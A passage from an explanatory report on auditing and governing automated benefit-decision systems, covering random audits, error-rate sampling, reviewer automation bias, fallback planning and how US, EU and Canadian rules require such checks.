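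One response is to estimate the missing outcomes. Lenders do this for rejected applicants and call it "reject inference", according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). The estimates are based on people the lender accepted, who may differ from those it rejected. If a benefits office refuses everyone who lacks a payslip, it has no accepted claims from such people to use in estimating how many are eligible.

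De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain all the relevant facts. They propose filling some of the gaps with judgments that experts consistently agree on. That can work if the experts are right, but it would preserve any mistake they all make, such as treating every late form as fraud.

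Appeals are a poor substitute, because someone with an adviser and a stable address is more likely to appeal than someone who is ill or has moved. Changes in their number can also mislead. If successful appeals fall from 200 to 100 a month, the system may have improved, or fewer people may be appealing because the office made the instructions harder to find in its letter.

A random audit avoids this problem. The office draws a random sample of refusals, and an experienced caseworker decides each one again from the original documents, contacting the claimant if something is missing. The caseworker must not see the system's answer. The office pays the people it wrongly refused. It also audits a sample of approvals.

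The number of cases depends on the precision the office wants. To measure an error rate p to within plus or minus m, at 95 percent confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

If about 5 percent of refusals are wrong, measuring the rate to within 2 percentage points takes an audit of 456 cases, and measuring it to within 1 point takes 1,825. Suppose each case takes two hours to review and a caseworker's time costs $60 an hour. The smaller audit then costs about $55,000 and the larger one about $219,000.

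The office can also spread the audits over the year and plot the results on a cumulative sum chart. Suppose it makes 2,000 refusals a month and audits 100 of them, at a cost of $12,000. It expects five to be wrong and sets k at 7.5 and h at 5. If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, the chart will take about three months on average to raise an alarm. By then the office will have wrongly refused about 300 more people than it would have at the old rate, compared with 1,200 if the problem lasts a year.

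If a vendor's model gives probabilities, the office can chart those as well. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a chart that checks whether events happen as often as a model predicts. If a model rates each of 100 refused claims as 10 percent likely to be eligible and auditors find that 25 are eligible, the model is overconfident. The chart needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so the vendor does not have to disclose how the model works.

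AI could make large audits cheaper. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a way to check labels that an AI has assigned to records. A second model reads every record. A person then reads every record that the second model flags or marks as ambiguous, every record that conflicts with other data, and a random sample of the rest. The researchers use the random sample to estimate how often the second model is wrong on the records no person reads, and they correct the totals for those errors. An office that does this should use a different model from the one that made the decisions, though even different models share many errors.

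Small audits may be inconclusive if errors are rare. In one of the paper's tests, a trial audit of 400 records found only four missed cases, too few to draw a conclusion. A 1,500-record audit was enough to show where to look next.

### How well do reviewers catch errors?

Many agencies rely on staff to check a system's decisions before they take effect. The government cases give little reason for confidence in these checks, because staff missed many errors in VA's blood-pressure claims and Michigan's fraud findings. However, those cases do not show how many errors staff caught.

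Reviewers tend to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. An accurate system can make this worse because reviewers spend nearly all their time confirming correct answers. If the system is wrong once in 300 cases, a reviewer who handles 30 a day sees an error about once every two weeks. Reviewers also cannot easily notice when a record is missing from the file.

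Reviewers introduce errors too. Suppose a system gets 4 percent of cases wrong. Staff catch 60 percent of those errors but wrongly overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

4% × 0.4 + 96% × 0.02 = 3.5%

The office has paid people to check every case and removed only about an eighth of the errors. If staff caught 90 percent of the errors and wrongly overturned 0.5 percent of the correct decisions, the error rate would fall to 0.9 percent. An agency therefore can't tell how much human review helps until it has measured both the share of errors that staff catch and the share of correct decisions that they overturn.

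The office can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. It adds 100 cases with known mistakes to their ordinary work and removes them before any letter goes out. If the reviewers catch 60, their true rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. An audit of the cases they overturned shows how often they were right to do so. The planted errors also help explain why reviewers have started overturning fewer decisions. If they still catch planted errors as often as before, the system has probably improved, but if they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking properly.

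Reviewers do better if they have the time and authority to disagree. If a file takes 30 minutes to decide and staff get three minutes to review it, they can do little more than confirm the system's answer. An office could instead have staff record their own decision on a random share of cases before they see the system's. This takes longer, but it shows how often staff reach a different answer when they haven't seen the system's.

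### What happens after an alarm

Detecting an error doesn't help if nobody has to act on it. By January 26, 2013, Winstein (2013) had charted a gap of 6.3 percentage points between Google's and the CDC's figures for the week ending January 19, in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*. Martin and colleagues point out that Google released its revised model more than nine months after the January peak. The VA was even slower to fix problems in its decisions on survivors' benefits, which still had similar defects more than five years after the first report.

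An agency can avoid such delays by deciding before launch what each kind of alarm requires and naming the person responsible. A benefits office might use three levels:

| Alarm | Example | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The mix of inputs or outputs changes | Head of the data team, within two days | Staff audit 50 extra cases of the affected kind |
| Restrict | Audited errors cross the chart's threshold | Head of the benefits service, the same day | Staff take over refusals and penalties |
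| Stop | The rule may be unlawful, or the system may have cut off a seriously ill person | A senior official outside the project, at once | The system stops and the fallback begins |

The official who can stop the system should be someone whose career does not depend on its success. Any staff member should be able to report a serious error to that official, who should have to reply in writing.

Suspending a system that decides about people is harder than suspending a nowcast. The New York Fed suspended its growth estimate without leaving anyone unable to pay rent. If a benefits office suspends its system without a fallback, all claimants wait, including those whose claims the system would have handled correctly. The office can limit the harm by stopping only the decisions that are going wrong. It can also continue existing payments and have staff first handle claims from people who face eviction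 or have no other income.

A component can also become unavailable while it is working well. An export-control order issued on June 12, 2026, led Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns and had lifted the restrictions by June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

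No drift chart could have predicted this. An office that receives 10,000 claims a month would have received about 6,300 in those 19 days. If it had kept enough staff to decide 2,000 a month, they would have decided about 1,300, leaving about 5,000 people waiting.

Returning to an earlier version is the quickest fallback if that version still runs. The June order named two models, so an office that had already tested an older Claude model could have switched to it. Switching would not have helped with the February ban, which covered all of Anthropic's products. To prepare for a ban like that, an office needs a model from another company or one that runs on the office's own computers, tested in advance on the whole pipeline. An earlier version can also be out of date. If the income limit changed in April, a version from March will apply the old limit.

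As a last resort, staff can decide cases without the system, but they lose that skill if they only review its answers. The monthly audit of 100 refusals provides enough practice for little more than one full-time caseworker. An office could have all its remaining caseworkers decide some ordinary claims from scratch every month, and switch the system off for a day each quarter to find out how many claims they can handle. This practice and testing would reduce the system's savings, so the office should include the cost when it decides whether to buy the system.

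After stopping a system, the agency has to correct the decisions already made using it. The cumulative sum chart gives a rough starting date, because the drift probably began soon after the total was last at zero. In the invented example, the total was last at zero in week 2, so the office would start with decisions from week 3 and check a sample of earlier ones. If the rule was wrong from the start, the agency has to reopen every case the rule affected.

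An office can correct the cases affected by drift only if it has kept each case's original inputs, the version of every model and the output of every step. It should reopen the cases itself, because waiting for appeals would leave out the people least able to make them. It must also send corrections to every other agency that received the wrong results. Otherwise a false fraud finding that one office has cancelled can still count against someone when they apply for housing.

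## Do current government rules require these checks?

Rules in the United States, the European Union and Canada call for testing before launch and monitoring afterwards when a system can seriously affect people. But they leave most details, including how many cases to test and how many errors to accept, to whoever builds or uses the system. Often that organization also decides whether its system is risky enough for the rules to apply.

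### The US memorandum

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually known by its number, M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued it in 2025. The memo covers federal agencies, with exceptions for national security systems and the intelligence agencies. It does not cover state governments, so it would not have applied to Michigan's fraud findings.

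Its safeguards apply only to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who gets a benefit, detecting benefit fraud, setting penalties and allocating care under public insurance. An agency can set the presumption aside if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasons.

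Agencies have to do seven things for a high-impact system:

1. Test it before deployment, in a way that reflects expected results in the real world. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can send it test cases and check the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment. This covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the cost. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
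3. Monitor it in use. Monitoring has to be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the way people use it, and includes periodic human review "where feasible".
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
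7. Let users and the public submit feedback.

These requirements are sensible, but M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test cases. An agency could test 30 cases, find no errors and report that it had tested the system, although 30 cases are too few to rule out frequent errors.

The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short, the officer approves them, and people can opt out when possible. All other high-impact systems had to meet the requirements by April 3, 2026, or the agency had to "safely discontinue" them.

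M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo, M-24-10. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds that most of the safeguards survived, but the new memo dropped the right to opt out and added the exemption for pilots. The paper also describes the new waiver test as more permissive. That seems doubtful, because M-24-10 already allowed waivers for an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

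Later documents have added to M-25-21 without replacing it. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to make sure that their language models put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and to update their policies by March 11, 2026, as Government Executive reported. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). That order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

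### Systems that the US rule can miss

M-25-21 does not count software as AI if people wrote all of its rules. People wrote Robodebt's income averaging rule, so a US agency could probably use the same method without having to follow any of the seven practices. The memo also applies only to the part of a system that uses AI. The VA's system for survivors' benefits may use AI to read death certificates, but fixed rules decided the claims and produced the defective letters.

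Pipelines of linked AI models can also fall outside the rules. According to an OMB footnote, AI can be part of a "decision or activity pipeline" in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Suppose a benefits office uses one model to summarize letters, another to match tax records and a third to suggest a decision, which an official signs. The office could argue that the first two only supply information and the third only advises the official. It would then have no high-impact system to test, even if the three together caused errors in 9 percent of claims.

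Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Under that reading, agencies can often use AI to screen résumés, summarize candidates and even score them without following the seven practices. OPM's advice concerns hiring, but the same definition of high-impact applies to benefits.

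Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). The dispute predates the memo. The Biden administration's rules also used "a principal basis", and Just Security argued that an output only has to be an important factor to qualify. It also argued that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had applied the phrase too narrowly.

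OPM requires an agency to treat a system as high-impact if officials in practice just approve what the AI produces, whatever the procedure is on paper. Planting errors would help reveal whether officials are doing this. OPM asks for "sampling and quality assurance" when AI screens résumés but does not specify how many cases to sample. Staff also may not have time for a real review. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

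### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive reported that agencies classed 445 of the total as high-impact. A recount, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), found another 110 in categories that OMB had told agencies to presume were high-impact, but that agencies had decided were not. Agencies therefore exempted about one such use for every four they classed as high-impact.

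These figures are only as reliable as the agencies' own reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to report and that the lists are never fully consistent.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* describes very different answers:

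| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; had one high-impact system |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact system, but had not finished its monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Retired one system; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
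| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; another still missed some requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS | Had published no update and did not reply |

An agency may have a legitimate reason to reclassify a system. The Energy Department's two systems were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and general office assistants like these may well make no decisions about people. The VA's 90 completed entries are weak evidence of safety, because an agency can record that it tested a system without publishing how often the system was wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the inventory for describing most systems in a single sentence.

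DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. The department had been through two government shutdowns but had also had a year's notice. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information for its more than 50 high-impact systems. It had also retired a tool, used since 2019, that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond.

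Other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking app for travelers, gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tracking tool back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the seven practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in progress". DHS moved one system, an airport screening tool, up to high-impact, but marked its appeal process "not applicable", even though an error could stop someone from traveling.

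In September, DHS went further and let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer can grant waivers without independent review and without notifying Congress or the public.

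A DHS waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer presumably has to report any waiver of the seven practices to OMB. But M-25-21 would not require the officer to report a waiver of the department's own ban on monitoring, because its reporting duty covers only those practices. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards for transparency.

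### Europe and Canada

The EU AI Act is a law that applies to companies as well as governments. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits, and also in many policing and migration uses. The company or agency that develops such a system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9), but it chooses the thresholds itself. An agency that uses the system must monitor it and suspend its use if it poses a serious risk (Article 26). Before first use, a public body must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights (Article 27).

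Developers can exempt a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people (Article 6). A model that scores claimants on their personal circumstances would normally count as profiling, so an agency could not take it out of the high-risk category by having an official sign each decision. This makes the Act stricter than OPM's reading of the US rule. For most public-sector uses, however, developers certify their own compliance without an outside inspector (Article 43). The Act also generally excludes purely rule-based software, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt.

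These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

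Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including systems based on fixed rules, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. Before launching a system, a department answers a long questionnaire about it and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with minor, easily reversed effects to Level IV for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects.

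The requirements increase with the level. From Level II upwards, the department must have a qualified expert review the system and must publish at least a summary of the review before launch. The expert can be a university researcher, a government employee or a contractor, so the review is not always independent. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

Grading by reversibility fits the advice to start by automating the decisions that are easiest to undo. But the department scores its own system, and it may treat a refused benefit as reversible because it can pay the money later, even if the claimant has been evicted by then.

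### Which checks are required?

The table shows how far the three sets of rules require six checks that could have caught or limited earlier failures. "Implied" means a general duty suggests the check without naming it.

| Check | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act (duties postponed) | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline comparison | Implied: benefit compared with existing process, 4(b)(ii) | Absent: thresholds set in advance, Art. 9(8) | Absent: reports on effectiveness only, 6.5 |
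| Whole-pipeline test | Absent: covers only the AI part, 1(b) | Implied: interaction with other AI systems, Art. 72(2) | Implied: outcomes checked against program law, 6.3 |
| Shadow run | Absent: pilots can affect real cases, 4(a)(i) | Absent: real-world testing optional, Arts. 9(7), 60 | Absent: bias testing before launch, 6.3 |
| Random audit | Implied: periodic human review, 4(b)(iii) | Implied: monitoring in use, Arts. 26(5), 72 | Implied: scheduled monitoring of outcomes, 6.3 |
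| Notice of vendor changes | Implied: monitoring must detect changes, 4(b)(iii) | Implied: new assessment after major changes, Art. 43(4) | Implied: access to every released version, 6.2 |
| Fallback | Implied: fail-safe, 4(b)(v); safe discontinuation, 4(a)(i) | Implied: plan for when risks materialize, Art. 27(1)(f) | Required at Levels III and IV, Appendix C |

Only one of the 18 entries is an explicit requirement. The lack of a shadow-run requirement matters most in the US, because an agency can use a pilot to refuse real people while the pilot is exempt from the seven practices. The EU's optional tests are safer in this respect, because the people running them must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

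Whether the rules require these checks for WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments, depends on interpretation. WISeR began three months before the April deadline, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes controlling health insurance costs. A six-year trial in six states does not seem "of limited scale and duration". But CMS could still argue that the AI is not a principal basis for refusals, because a clinician has to review each one.

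None of the three sets of rules directly requires a vendor to warn an agency about every change to a model. An agency can demand such warnings in its contracts if its staff know to ask. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because their policies did not require it. An office that had learned to insist on testing rights, for example, had no regular way to pass that lesson on to the next buyer.

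All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies. The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, so the finding may not hold for other agencies. In October, GSA issued AI contract terms that agencies could use immediately, before it finished a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### Delay or self-certification

Many officials think the greater danger is that safeguards slow agencies down. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire a federal employee at 87 days and says agencies were avoiding AI because they interpreted the high-impact standard too cautiously. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) similarly presents M-25-21 as a way to avoid "new layers of approvals".

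These checks cause delays, but some cause far more than others. A large office can easily run a random audit of refusals, while a long shadow run costs more and delays the launch. Small agencies would find either difficult. Langevin notes that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedures when larger departments had theirs in place. OPM reminds agencies that they can still use a system classed as high-impact, so the designation need not cause much delay.

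Critics are more worried that agencies judge themselves. An agency classifies its own system, chooses a reviewer from its own staff and grants its own waivers. Chief AI officers decide on waivers, but the White House fact sheet describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", and someone whose job is to promote AI is badly placed to stop a project.

The rules also make it easier to reclassify a system as not high-impact than to get a waiver. An agency has to certify a waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. It doesn't have to renew a reclassification each year, and it gives OMB the full reasoning only if OMB asks. This may be why FedScoop found several reclassifications in April but only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had that waiver for a document search tool, even though the tool wasn't classed as high-impact.

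Agencies were already complying poorly with federal AI rules before M-25-21. A 2023 study cited by Langevin could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions those earlier rules required, and found that nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventories. OMB could test the critics' suspicion with fairly little work by asking reviewers from outside each agency to re-examine 30 of the 110 exempted systems, chosen at random.
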